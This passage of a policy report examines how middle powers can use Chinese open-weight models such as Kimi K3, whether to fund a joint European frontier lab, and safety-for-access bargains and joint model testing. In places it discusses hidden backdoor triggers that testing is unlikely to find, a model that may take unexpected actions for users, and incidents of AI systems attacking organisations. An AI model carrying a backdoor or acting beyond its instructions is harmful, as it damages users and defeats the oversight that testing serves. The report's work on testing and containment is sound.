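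Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end the releases, because the state already watches the domestic internet closely. He considers an AI-assisted attack on Chinese interests a more likely cause. Woodward and Rogoyski see the same danger for countries that treat Chinese models as insurance against the United States. The test results make that danger more pressing. Potkin's sources said that Chinese officials were deeply worried about what Mythos could do to Chinese systems, and a Chinese company has since publicly released a model that hacks about as well. In July, analysts were already warning that policy might soon change because Chinese models were catching up so quickly (Shen, 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*).

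If the releases stopped, a country would keep the models it had. The loss would hardly affect its tax office for a year or two, but it would affect its cyber defenders much sooner. If METR's November 2026 estimate holds, the length of tasks the best models can handle will double every 3.6 months, growing about tenfold in a year.

The United States could also make Chinese models harder to use. Some American experts want their government to regulate them. Chatham House warns that mixing American, Chinese and European suppliers can make all of them suspicious, especially in defence and essential infrastructure. However, it still considers open-weight models a good way to avoid depending on a single company, provided a country has the experts to combine and maintain several systems. A government could also keep non-Chinese models in reserve, such as those from France's Mistral, though they may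 be weaker.

On balance, K3 protects a government well against a sudden American cut-off but does little to keep it from falling behind. A government can reasonably use K3 for work that doesn't depend on newer versions, but it should not assume that Beijing will always provide a better model.

### What to test before use

Before adopting K3, a government should test it on the tasks it plans to use it for and in every language its citizens will use. CAISI found that answers from an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, were heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English, Spanish and Arabic. Officials in Singapore who tested that model only in English would have underestimated the censorship their Chinese-speaking citizens would encounter.

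K3 needs closer testing if it will act without supervision. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warns in its release notes that the model may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous, and advises setting explicit limits. Testers can give it vague instructions in a copy of the ministry's systems that contains no real data, and see whether it deletes or sends anything it shouldn't. They should also test it with any filters the government adds, because K3's own safeguards allowed attempts at hacking.

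The files need checking too. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, shows whether a download is identical to the one Moonshot published. It would reveal tampering on the hosting site but not a fault that Moonshot introduced. The model also needs new tests after every important change, including further training, a move to K3.1 Pro or compression to fit on fewer chips.

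Testing will still miss rare failures. If testers run 3,000 independent trials and see no serious error, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. A national service that handles 100,000 requests a day could therefore make as many as 100 serious errors daily.

Testing is even less useful against a hidden trigger, a word or phrase that makes a model behave in a way it otherwise would not. K3 uses about 160,000 tokens, which gives roughly 6.6 × 10²⁰ possible four-token sequences. Trying them all at a million a second would take about 20 million years. The British and American testers reported no such trigger in K3, but they were measuring its hacking ability, not searching for triggers. Investigators could start with the training data if they had it, as they do for Apertus, but Moonshot published only the finished parameters.

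American closed models could have hidden triggers too, and a foreign government can examine those models even less than it can examine K3. With K3, the government can at least cut the model off from the internet, record everything it does and restrict what it can change. An assistant that drafts benefits decisions for an official to approve can do far less damage than one that issues them itself.

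## Whether middle powers should build a frontier laboratory together

A government that relies on Chinese open-weight models needs Beijing to keep allowing their release. Middle powers could avoid that dependence by training a frontier model themselves, and several of them together could spend far more on it than South Korea can alone. European leaders argued about this throughout autumn 2026. In December, seven EU countries announced a small joint laboratory.

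### Europe's dispute over building or adopting

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, argued in a 15 October essay, "Build or surrender", that leaving frontier models to the United States and China is "a fundamental mistake", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*. He argues that Europe made the same mistake with the internet and now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. The owner of a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. Jarek Kutylowski, head of the translation company DeepL, adds that software firms now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries, and that without European models this money goes to the United States.

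Mensch has an obvious commercial interest, since Mistral reached a valuation of €21 billion in September, wants to raise more capital and plans to increase its computing power sixfold within a year. His interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but the €260 billion covers cloud services and software in general, so a European frontier model would bring back only part of it. The warning about owners who set the terms also applies much less to open-weight models, because nobody can raise the price of a copy a customer already has.

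However, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in September that Europe could gain enormously from AI without developing frontier technology, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. Only 20% of EU companies used AI in 2025, so most had yet to benefit from existing models. Max Junestrand, head of the Swedish legal software company Legora, considers a competitive European frontier laboratory unrealistic and would rather see Europe build applications on models it buys, according to *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026). Junestrand has a commercial interest too, since Legora sells applications.

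Mistral's results give some support to von der Leyen. On 6 October, Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's ML4* (2026) reported the company's claim that its new model, Mistral Large 4, would be the strongest open-weight model outside China. Mistral was not claiming to beat the Chinese open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones. Huxiu reports that one Mistral customer had already switched to Chinese open-weight models running on European servers and halved its costs.

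President Macron sided with those who want to build. At a Paris conference that ended on 3 December, he said there was "no other choice for Europeans [than] to accelerate on this road", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. He also called for more public and private investment, as Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reports.

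The joint laboratory, announced at the same conference, is called the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Its founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission (Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026)). It will be a non-profit that combines public computing time with €800 million of private money over five years (Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026)). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

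EFAI is closer to von der Leyen's position than Macron's language suggests. According to Le Fil IA's AI-written summary, *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), EFAI will study new designs, such as models of the physical world, and will have 100 million hours of GPU time a year. That equals about 11,400 GPUs running nonstop. South Korea plans to buy 10,000 for its frontier project alone.

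The EU has a larger plan for computing power. In July it offered €10 billion of public money for seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, and hoped to attract another €20 billion from investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). But Stan (2026) puts the money actually committed at about €1 billion and notes that the chips will still be American (*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*).

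### A plan for reaching the frontier

Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, set out what a full attempt would require in *The Moonshot* (2026), an essay written days after the June withdrawal. He assumes that allies can't rely on American models and that the best models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage. If both are true, he argues, a middle power needs a frontier model of its own, and a cheaper project that falls short is "sovereignty theatre".

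Leicht puts the total at roughly $500 billion over four years. The items in the essay add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips and the data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to voters, industries and host regions to keep their support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented computing power until the data centres are ready | $25 billion |
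| Buying the useful parts of companies such as Mistral and Cohere | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help with research in the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht says the computing figures may be off by a lot but should be of the right order of magnitude, and a rough check supports this. Leicht budgets $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including its share of the building. A one-gigawatt data centre usually costs nearly $40 billion, and Leicht estimates that 3 million chips would need 5–6 gigawatts, which works out at around $73,000 per chip. Leicht adds a premium because the project would be new to building data centres and would enter a crowded market. The EU's gigafactory plan works out at only about $49,000 per chip, which looks too low.

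The staff budget is so high because the project would have to hire people away from American laboratories and replace the company shares they gave up. It would pay about 150 senior researchers $5–8 million a year each. They would bring knowledge as well as skill, and Leicht calls such hiring "somewhat legal industrial espionage". Gaining knowledge this way may become harder, since American laboratories are keeping more of their work secret even from their own staff.

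The project would cost $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five largest American technology companies may spend on capital projects in 2026. But that is over 400 times EFAI's initial funding, and the seven gigafactories together would supply less than a quarter of the chips the project would need.

### Members, control and American resistance

Leicht proposes the EU, Canada and Australia as founding members. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they would reliably take part because they depend on American security guarantees. Washington could also lure a member away by offering it data centres and an exemption from export controls. To prevent this, members would contribute most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, and any country that left early would lose its stake.

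A small group of founders would run the laboratory much like a private company. Each government would appoint a "project czar", a senior official with a team of AI experts, who would explain the project to ministers and tell the project's leaders what limits the ministers had set. Governments would own most of the laboratory at first, as European governments once did with the aircraft maker Airbus, and could sell shares later.

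The United States could stop the project by blocking exports of Nvidia's chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would respond to a block by withholding supplies the American industry needs, such as ASML's lithography machines, raw materials and, if the East Asian countries joined, memory chips. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the project, since it can't make chips without these supplies.

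The shield would hurt both sides, because the coalition's chips come from the same factories as everyone else's and holding back machines or materials would eventually reduce its own supply. Leicht also admits that protecting the laboratory this way would use up the coalition's best bargaining tool. Members could instead use it to demand assured access to American models, which would cost much less than $500 billion.

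Leicht doesn't expect anyone to carry out the plan ("in the real world, none of this will happen") and for now recommends access deals, investment and closer ties with American developers. The essay is useful mainly as a list of what reaching the frontier would require. A government that says it will get there for a few billion euros has to explain which of these requirements it can avoid.

The weakest part of the essay is its case against "fast-followers", developers that stay a few months behind the leaders. Leicht argues that if America restricts access to its best models, followers will no longer be able to see what they are copying, and if it doesn't, countries can buy access. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at hacking about five months after the United States restricted Mythos 5. This is an imperfect test, because the public could use Fable for most of that time. But it suggests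 that a country can stay fairly close to the frontier without building frontier models itself, at least while versions of the best models remain on sale.

### Budgeting for a target that moves

A laboratory that takes three years to produce its first leading model has to match what the leaders will be spending by then. In three years, a final training run will cost about 43 times what it does today if the cost keeps growing about 3.5-fold a year, or eight times if growth slows to a doubling each year.

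Governments tend to fix a budget in advance. To estimate how far behind this would leave the coalition, suppose it sets aside four times what a leading model costs today.

| Growth in cost per year | Cost after three years, compared with today | How far the coalition's spending would trail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 1 year |
| 2.5 times | 16 times | 1.5 years |
| 3.5 times | 43 times | 1.9 years |

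The highest growth rate for training costs, 3.5 times a year, is unlikely to last. If the five largest American technology companies multiplied their total capital spending by 3.5 each year from $700 billion in 2026, they would spend about $30 trillion in 2029, roughly what the American economy produces in a year. A single training run is a small part of their spending, so its cost can grow faster than the total for a while by taking a larger share. But shortages of money and power would eventually slow that growth, and a cheaper way to train models could lower the cost suddenly.

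The estimate could also be too low, because it counts only the final training run. Leicht points out that a laboratory needs far more computing power for experiments and for the AI agents that help its researchers. If agents take over more of the research, this part of the cost could grow faster than training.

Leicht's budget already allows for American laboratories adding chips beyond their current plans. But if they ended up with twice as many chips as Leicht assumes, matching them would add another $275–300 billion and bring the total close to $800 billion. The coalition would also have to keep spending after it reached the frontier, since Leicht expects a frontier model to help for "about three months" before a better one is needed.

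Matching a fixed level of capability, by contrast, keeps getting cheaper. If efficiency continues to improve at its recent rate, building a model as good as today's best will take only about 4% as much computing power in three years. A coalition that wanted only such a model could then build one for very little money, or wait for someone else to publish one.

### When building, adopting or leverage pays

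Whether a joint laboratory is worthwhile depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues describe four futures, which differ in the speed of progress and the size of the frontier gap.

| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap | Adopt for Advantage | Transform or Die |
| Large gap | Tiered Access | Chokepoint World |

If cheap models are nearly as good as the best ones, a joint laboratory has little to offer, whether progress is fast or slow. Countries can use the cheap models, and they gain most by getting their companies and public services to use them well. When progress is fast, they also have to adopt new models quickly, and a laboratory that takes three years to build can't help with that.

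Leicht's plan is meant for Chokepoint World, but it is also most likely to fail there, because costs grow quickly and Washington has strong reason to block the supply of chips. Building a shared laboratory makes most sense when the gap is large but progress is slow. Cheap models are then a poor substitute, but the laboratory has time to catch up, and its model stays useful for more than three months. Europe's satellite navigation system succeeded under similar conditions.

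Judging by METR's time horizons and Kimi K3.1 Pro's results, late 2026 looks most like the case of fast progress and a fairly small gap, which favours adoption for now. Relying only on adoption is risky, because the gap could widen if AI agents speed up the leaders' research and the leaders keep the best agents for themselves.

Supply-chain leverage is the best hedge against uncertainty about how AI will develop. Winter-Levy and colleagues consider it valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. The Netherlands has this leverage through ASML, so it doesn't have to predict which future will arrive, and ASML earns money from its machines in the meantime. Most countries have nothing comparable and would have to join a coalition with one that does, or spend years developing a specialty.

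Some writers also hope Europe can gain leverage from its factories. In another essay, "Alliance Engine", Leicht argues that European manufacturers have data and expertise that could be combined with American models. The economist Caffarra thinks such integration would be dangerous (*‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, 2026), having already argued that it would leave Europe even more dependent on American companies (*“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, 2026). This is a good objection to sharing data, because a manufacturer can't take back what an American company has already learned from its data, but it doesn't apply to lithography machines, since the Netherlands can refuse to deliver the next one.

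Caffarra also rejects the idea that Europe must do almost anything to have the latest models. Caffarra is criticising *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario published the day before the June withdrawal, in which Europe falls behind in AI and becomes poor and irrelevant. Caudron's *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* responds to the same scenario by recommending a "marathon" towards useful adoption. It argues that no superpower could use AI to dominate others without bringing down the world order, itself included. That may be true of an all-out attack, but the United States cut off its allies in June without causing that collapse. Adoption is a sound strategy for most of the economy, but it leaves a country exposed to this more ordinary pressure.

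### What the laboratory would do to safety

A joint laboratory could be safer than the national projects it replaced. Its members could share the cost of testers, secure buildings and containment. It would also have little need to rush products out at first, because governments would pay for it and be its main customers.

The risk of an accident would depend heavily on whether a joint laboratory replaced the national projects or was added to them. Suppose three national laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of a serious containment failure in a year. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If the three merge into one equally careful laboratory, the chance falls to 10%. If all three continue and an equally careful joint laboratory becomes the fourth, it rises to 34%. The percentages are invented, but they show why a coalition should ask members to close their own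 frontier projects. Leicht's plan would absorb companies such as Mistral, mainly to get their staff and technology.

The laboratory could also make American developers less careful by reducing their lead. In the racing model, if China is 0.2 behind the United States and has an enmity of 0.5, a coalition that gets within 0.1 of the United States lowers American safety only if the coalition's own enmity is above 0.25. Friendly allies could catch up without much harm, but they are unlikely to spend $500 billion on a laboratory while they trust Washington. If Washington cut them off and this persuaded them to build one, it would also make them more hostile.

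Leicht's plan does little to prevent this. It sets no conditions under which the laboratory would stop, and it doesn't require outside testing. The czars' teams would resemble the British task force that became the first AI safety institute, but part of their job would be to tell governments when they were close to "impeding progress". The rule that keeps members from leaving also makes the plan less safe, because a government that pulled out because it thought a model was dangerous would lose everything it had invested.

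A joint laboratory would be safer if its members published stopping conditions before training began. For example, they could agree to halt training if a model completes an attack on a well-defended simulated network, and to resume only once testers have confirmed that the laboratory can contain the model. Any member should be able to call for such a halt without losing its stake.

A halt would be expensive because the leaders would keep going. If the cost of building a leading model doubles every year, a six-month halt raises it by 41%. If the cost grows 3.5-fold a year, the increase is 87%. The coalition would need to set this money aside in advance, or its members would face strong pressure to ignore their own conditions for halting the first time one applied.

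Outside testers would need access to the training records and the power to block a release. The EU's AI Office has legal powers over developers, but it is part of the Commission, which would be supervising a laboratory it had helped to create. Britain's AI Security Institute would be more independent if Britain stayed out of the project. The coalition could also pay the laboratory in stages and make each payment depend on passing safety tests. In South Korea's contest, by contrast, passing each stage depends mostly on benchmarks and popularity.

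The members would also have to decide who holds the model's parameters. Leicht expects some governments to want secure data centres on their own soil, but each extra copy of the parameters gives thieves another target. Publishing the parameters would give all members equal access, but it would also give access to everyone else, and the members could not recall a dangerous model. CFG, a think tank that supported an earlier plan for a European frontier initiative, wanted that initiative to focus on more reliable models and have appropriate security measures. A laboratory with that aim could publish its safety research and keep its most capable models closed.

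EFAI is far too small to put pressure on American developers, and it may never compete with them directly because it is interested in new designs. Leicht thinks these designs are unlikely to succeed, because a laboratory with more computing power would probably find a better one first. But governments could expand EFAI quickly after another cut-off, when they would be least willing to accept delays. Stopping conditions and outside testing would be easier to agree on before EFAI opens in 2027.

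## Trading safety commitments for access, and testing models jointly

Most middle powers will keep relying on American and Chinese models for years, whatever EFAI achieves. They could make that dependence safer by trading safety commitments for a binding promise of continued access. They could also share the work of testing models. A country can do both without keeping up with the leaders, but it needs the leaders' cooperation.

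### What each side would promise

Assured access is a binding promise that a country may keep using a foreign frontier model. The Carnegie Endowment and Stanford memo from a workshop on 17 June 2026 suggests that the United States could offer it in exchange for safety and security commitments. The memo predicts some demand for this even if cheap models meet most needs, because countries may want the best models for a few special purposes, probably including cyber defence.

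The memo leaves the terms open. A bargain might look something like this:

| Promise | Who makes it | How the other side could check | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model available on the same terms as for Americans | US government | The customer would notice a cut-off at once | Lost sales, and the partner's own commitments lapse |
| Give notice and reasons before any suspension | US government | The customer compares the notice with test results | The same |
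| Protect the model from theft and copying | Customer country | Usage records and inspections of data centres | Suspension or a lower level of access |
| Report serious incidents quickly | Customer country | The developer compares reports with its own logs | Fewer new models or chips |
| Test and contain any frontier model built at home | Customer country | Visits by foreign testers | Loss of access |

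If Washington breached the agreement by cutting off access, the customer would know within minutes, but it would find the breach hard to punish and would have no quick way to get the service back. Washington might never learn that the customer had let someone copy a model's abilities, but if it did, it could end the customer's access overnight.

The promise would have to come from the US government, because the June order overrode whatever Anthropic had agreed with its customers. It also couldn't be absolute, because somebody must be able to switch a model off if anyone can get round its safeguards. Under a rule of equal treatment, Washington could still suspend a model for safety reasons, but it would have to do so for Americans and foreigners alike. The June letter would have broken that rule because it applied only to foreigners.

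In the racing model, the effect of Washington's promise of access depends heavily on whether the rival trusts it. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by its closest rival's enmity. Suppose the rival is a middle power 0.1 behind, and American success is worth 0.8 to it with access and nothing without. If it trusts the promise completely, its enmity is 0.2 and the leader's safety level can reach 0.5. If it thinks there is only an even chance that Washington will keep its word, its enmity is 0.6 and the safety level is about 0.17. With no promise, the level would be 0.1, so a half-trusted promise adds only about 0.07, compared with 0.4 for a fully trusted one.

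A fallback would help the same country. If it could run an open-weight model worth 0.6 to it during a cut-off, it could accept a safety level of 0.33 with the half-trusted promise, compared with 0.25 without the promise. Countries should therefore keep their fallbacks even if they get a deal, and Washington has a reason to let them.

### Why the bargain is hard to strike

The first problem is that, according to the memo, many countries do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and without trust a promise matters less than what each side can do to the other. Participants may have been unusually gloomy because the workshop took place five days after the letter to Anthropic, while both models were still offline, but the memo's point doesn't depend on the date. The memo does not settle how a promise could survive a change of administration. Congress could help by writing the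 conditions for a suspension into law, since a later president can drop a policy much more easily than a statute.

Bargaining power is also very unequal. According to the Carnegie Endowment and Stanford, a deal looks most workable for countries with something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. It is unclear what a country without such assets could offer. Even a country with them may be able to use the threat of withholding them only once, because suppliers will then look for alternatives.

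The third problem is that many governments don't worry much about catastrophic risk. According to the memo, poorer countries worry more about AI replacing informal workers and reducing the value of the work these countries do for global companies. Their governments would see safety commitments as a sacrifice for somebody else's priorities.

This may be less of an obstacle than it looks, because a country with no frontier laboratory gives up almost nothing by promising to contain frontier models and might sign for access alone. But its promise would also do little for safety. Commitments matter most from countries that could build a dangerous model, such as South Korea, and those countries will want more in return.

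Participants also doubted that the US government could run such a complicated policy. Philanthropic organisations have begun to broker agreements between American laboratories and poorer countries for particular uses. These agreements may provide useful services that people would otherwise not get, but the organisations can't promise that the Commerce Department won't interfere with them.

### Frazier's tiered access

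Frazier made a more generous proposal in April 2025, when the diffusion rule was about to limit most countries' chip imports. Under "tiered technology access agreements", countries would share AI technology by default and would have to justify withholding any of it. Members of the lowest tier would share basic research infrastructure and harmless datasets. Countries that accepted more transparency would move to higher tiers and get more advanced capabilities.

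In Frazier's scheme, a country could choose its tier by choosing its obligations, whereas under the diffusion rule Washington assigned each country to a tier. Members would undergo technical monitoring and regular inspections. Those that kept the rules would get preferential access to scarce goods such as advanced chips, and those that broke them would face penalties. Frazier admits that members would lose some of the domestic control that many of them seek through AI sovereignty. The scheme could start among close allies and expand later.

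The default in favour of sharing improves on the memo's bargain, in which the United States grants access at its discretion. But Frazier also allows "clear security carve-outs", and almost any exception for national security would have permitted the June cut-off. Someone other than the supplier therefore needs to judge whether the reason is good enough. A panel of testers from several member countries could do this within days if it had access to the model, although a government that believed it faced an emergency would probably cut off access first and let the panel review the decision afterwards.

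### How AI safety institutes test together

Such testers already have an organisation, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which several governments founded in November 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes how the network later changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and concentrated on the science of testing. Britain has coordinated it since a meeting in San Diego, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

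The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' joint exercises are mainly tests of testing methods. In the first, the network ran one model on two software testing platforms, Inspect and Moonshot (which is unrelated to the company behind Kimi K3). Members wrote down how they had run the tests, fixed the code together and discussed how differences in method affected the results. The second exercise, in February 2025, measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

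The third joint testing exercise, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents and was led by Britain, Singapore and Japan. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists three problem areas: fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Australia, Canada, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The UK AI Security Institute says the aim was to establish common best practice for testing agents. It does not list the United States or China among the participants.

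Countries can't rely on each other's test results without shared methods. Suppose two institutes each send 200 harmful requests to the same model, and it refuses 80% of them in one country and 86% in the other. With so few requests, a difference of up to about seven percentage points could easily be due to chance. The gap could also mean that one institute counts a half-answer as a refusal, or that the model refuses less reliably in one country's language. If the institutes used the same requests, settings and scoring rules, they can rule out most of these explanations and see whether there is a real problem.

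The network has started to write such rules down. Members discussed best practice at a meeting in Seoul, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. A guide from July 2026, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, covers how to choose an evaluation's aims and tests. Joint testing can save a small country a lot of money, because it doesn't need its own experts on every danger if it can trust a British test for hacking and contribute, say, a Swahili test in return.

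### What rivals can share

Washington and Beijing are much less willing than allies to test each other's models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks of joint safety research. It might make AI more capable, because some safety methods, such as training models on human feedback, also improve performance. It might help the weaker side catch up. It might reveal secrets, since a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons contains knowledge about those weapons. And one side might hide a backdoor in software that both use.

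The paper finds that research on verification and shared protocols may be especially suitable. Verification means checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, such as a limit on how it uses its computers. Shared protocols are agreed procedures that set out, for example, when to stop a dangerous test and whom to call. A rival would learn little from either about how to build a better model, though a careless verification scheme could still expose a data centre's secrets.

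The Open Skies Treaty, an arms control agreement, is a good precedent for joint AI testing. It let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The country being observed could first inspect the plane to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, or supply its own plane. Similarly, China could let foreign testers run agreed software on a Chinese computer after its own engineers had inspected it, so that the testers would get the results but never the model's parameters.

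American and Chinese scientists already work together often. China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues. The two governments have cooperated less, although they agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### What testers miss without early access

Testers need access to a model before its release. If they get it afterward, they can still warn users, but users will already have faced any faults, and nobody can recall an open-weight model like Kimi K3. Testers also need access to versions without safeguards and to models that a developer uses only internally, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

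Testing before release takes time. At METR's estimated growth rate, the length of tasks the best models can handle increases by about a fifth in 30 days. If only one developer waited a month, it would lose about a seventh of a seven-month lead. Having all leading developers wait equally long would leave their order unchanged, which is the best argument for making early access a common rule instead of asking one company at a time.

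### What governments agreed in autumn 2026

Governments tried several times in autumn 2026 to agree on common rules, but none of the results is legally binding. The most detailed is the Paris Call of 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signatories, with six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but left out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as Mistral and Cohere, the main hopes for French and Canadian AI sovereignty.

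Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Covering training and internal use goes further than many laws do, and would be very useful in a case like OpenAI's. The promise on outside testing is weaker, because developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies also agree to publish test findings in a standard format, unless the findings are sensitive. They will explore whether a cooperation mechanism "would help" with warnings about incidents.

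The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The declaration also does not address cut-offs, so governments that had lost access to a frontier model five months earlier signed it alongside the model's developer without a promise that they wouldn't lose access again.

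The United States and China have a separate arrangement. In New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The talks did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The presidents' Washington summit that week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But both governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents, in almost identical words (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*).

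In November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

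The two governments have not said publicly how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, who will staff the channel or what happens after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Other countries are not part of the channel, so if an American model broke into a French company again, Beijing might hear about it before Paris did.

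The United Nations is open to every country but has achieved the least so far. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day Guterres told the Security Council that two existing UN bodies could help: a scientific panel that gives all countries the same evidence, and a regular dialogue on AI governance (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

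No government has yet committed to the framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so a successor will have to push for it. The most practical idea from Barbados may be participants' smaller proposal for shared regional pools of GPUs, which would give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. Rich countries could offer these pools in return for safety commitments, and the offer would appeal to governments that care more about development than about catastrophic risk.

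### Whether agreements come too late

Guterres said that governments are too often "playing catch-up". If METR's estimate holds, the best models will handle tasks ten times as long by the time governments are due to agree on the proposed framework. The testing network took 20 months from its founding to publish its guide to automated evaluation. Projects that include rival powers can be even slower. Bucknall and colleagues mention ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that is nine years behind schedule.

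This is a strong objection to any agreement that lists specific tests or dangers, because the list will be out of date by the time the agreement takes effect. The objection matters less for an agreement about procedure. A rule that testers get every new frontier model 30 days before release, or that a developer must warn any organisation its model has attacked, works just as well for a model ten times as capable. Testers can choose the tests and update them without new negotiations. An alert channel would also be useful from its first day if someone responds to the alerts.

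### Whether access deals entrench the leaders

A second objection is that such deals would make the leaders' position permanent. Vashistha complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) that other countries have little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Under an access bargain, the United States would set the safety conditions, inspect its customers and decide who had broken the rules. Giving countries American chips as a reward for complying would make them more dependent on the United States. A country that agreed not to build its own frontier model would also lose one of the few threats it can use in negotiations.

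These countries already depend on the United States, and a written bargain would at least limit what Washington may do to them, though the limits offer little protection if Washington can ignore them. A deal would be fairer if customers could inspect the supplier's models too, if it expired after a few years, and if it left them free to use other suppliers.

Countries may not stay free to work with both the United States and China. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, and China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both. ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) quotes the US State Department as saying that countries "can’t be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while seriously engaging in initiatives with a competing vision. Brookings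 discusses an earlier draft letter that objected to "duplicative initiatives" without naming China, so American allies could reasonably wonder whether the objection covered their own joint projects.

Middle powers would be in a better position if they negotiated together. Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which they would pool whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, but each control its own applications. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and factories, where buyers care about who controls a system as well as its price. Governments would commit to buying from each other's companies, giving them reliable customers and operating data.

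Brookings thinks the plan would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, while European and national funds can plausibly provide tens of billions. Middle powers would also still depend on American chips. Noetra, a Japanese project that Brookings considers a promising start, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs. Brookings also expects Washington to resist, perhaps with new conditions on chip licences, and advises middle powers not to use their strengths in chipmaking equipment and memory as a threat. Carnegie and Stanford's workshop suggests that this is too accommodating, since a country that nobody expects to retaliate has little to back up a promise of access. The two positions are compatible if middle powers make clear how much others depend on them but don't cut off supplies, because an embargo would speed up the search for other suppliers.

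Chatham House warns that mixing suppliers creates suspicion. This would be less of a concern if middle powers bought together and held every supplier to the same published conditions.

Those conditions could include safety. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment and Stanford think an alternative to the American and Chinese systems is possible only if a coalition agrees on standards for buying and using AI, and they expect each member to be tempted by a separate deal with Washington. The same standards would be useful even without an alternative system. If Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU refused to buy any frontier model that their testers had not seen 30 days before release, a developer would have to accept a month's delay or lose a very large market. Washington would find it harder to call this arrangement a rival bloc than to call a joint laboratory one, because the members would still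 be buying American models.
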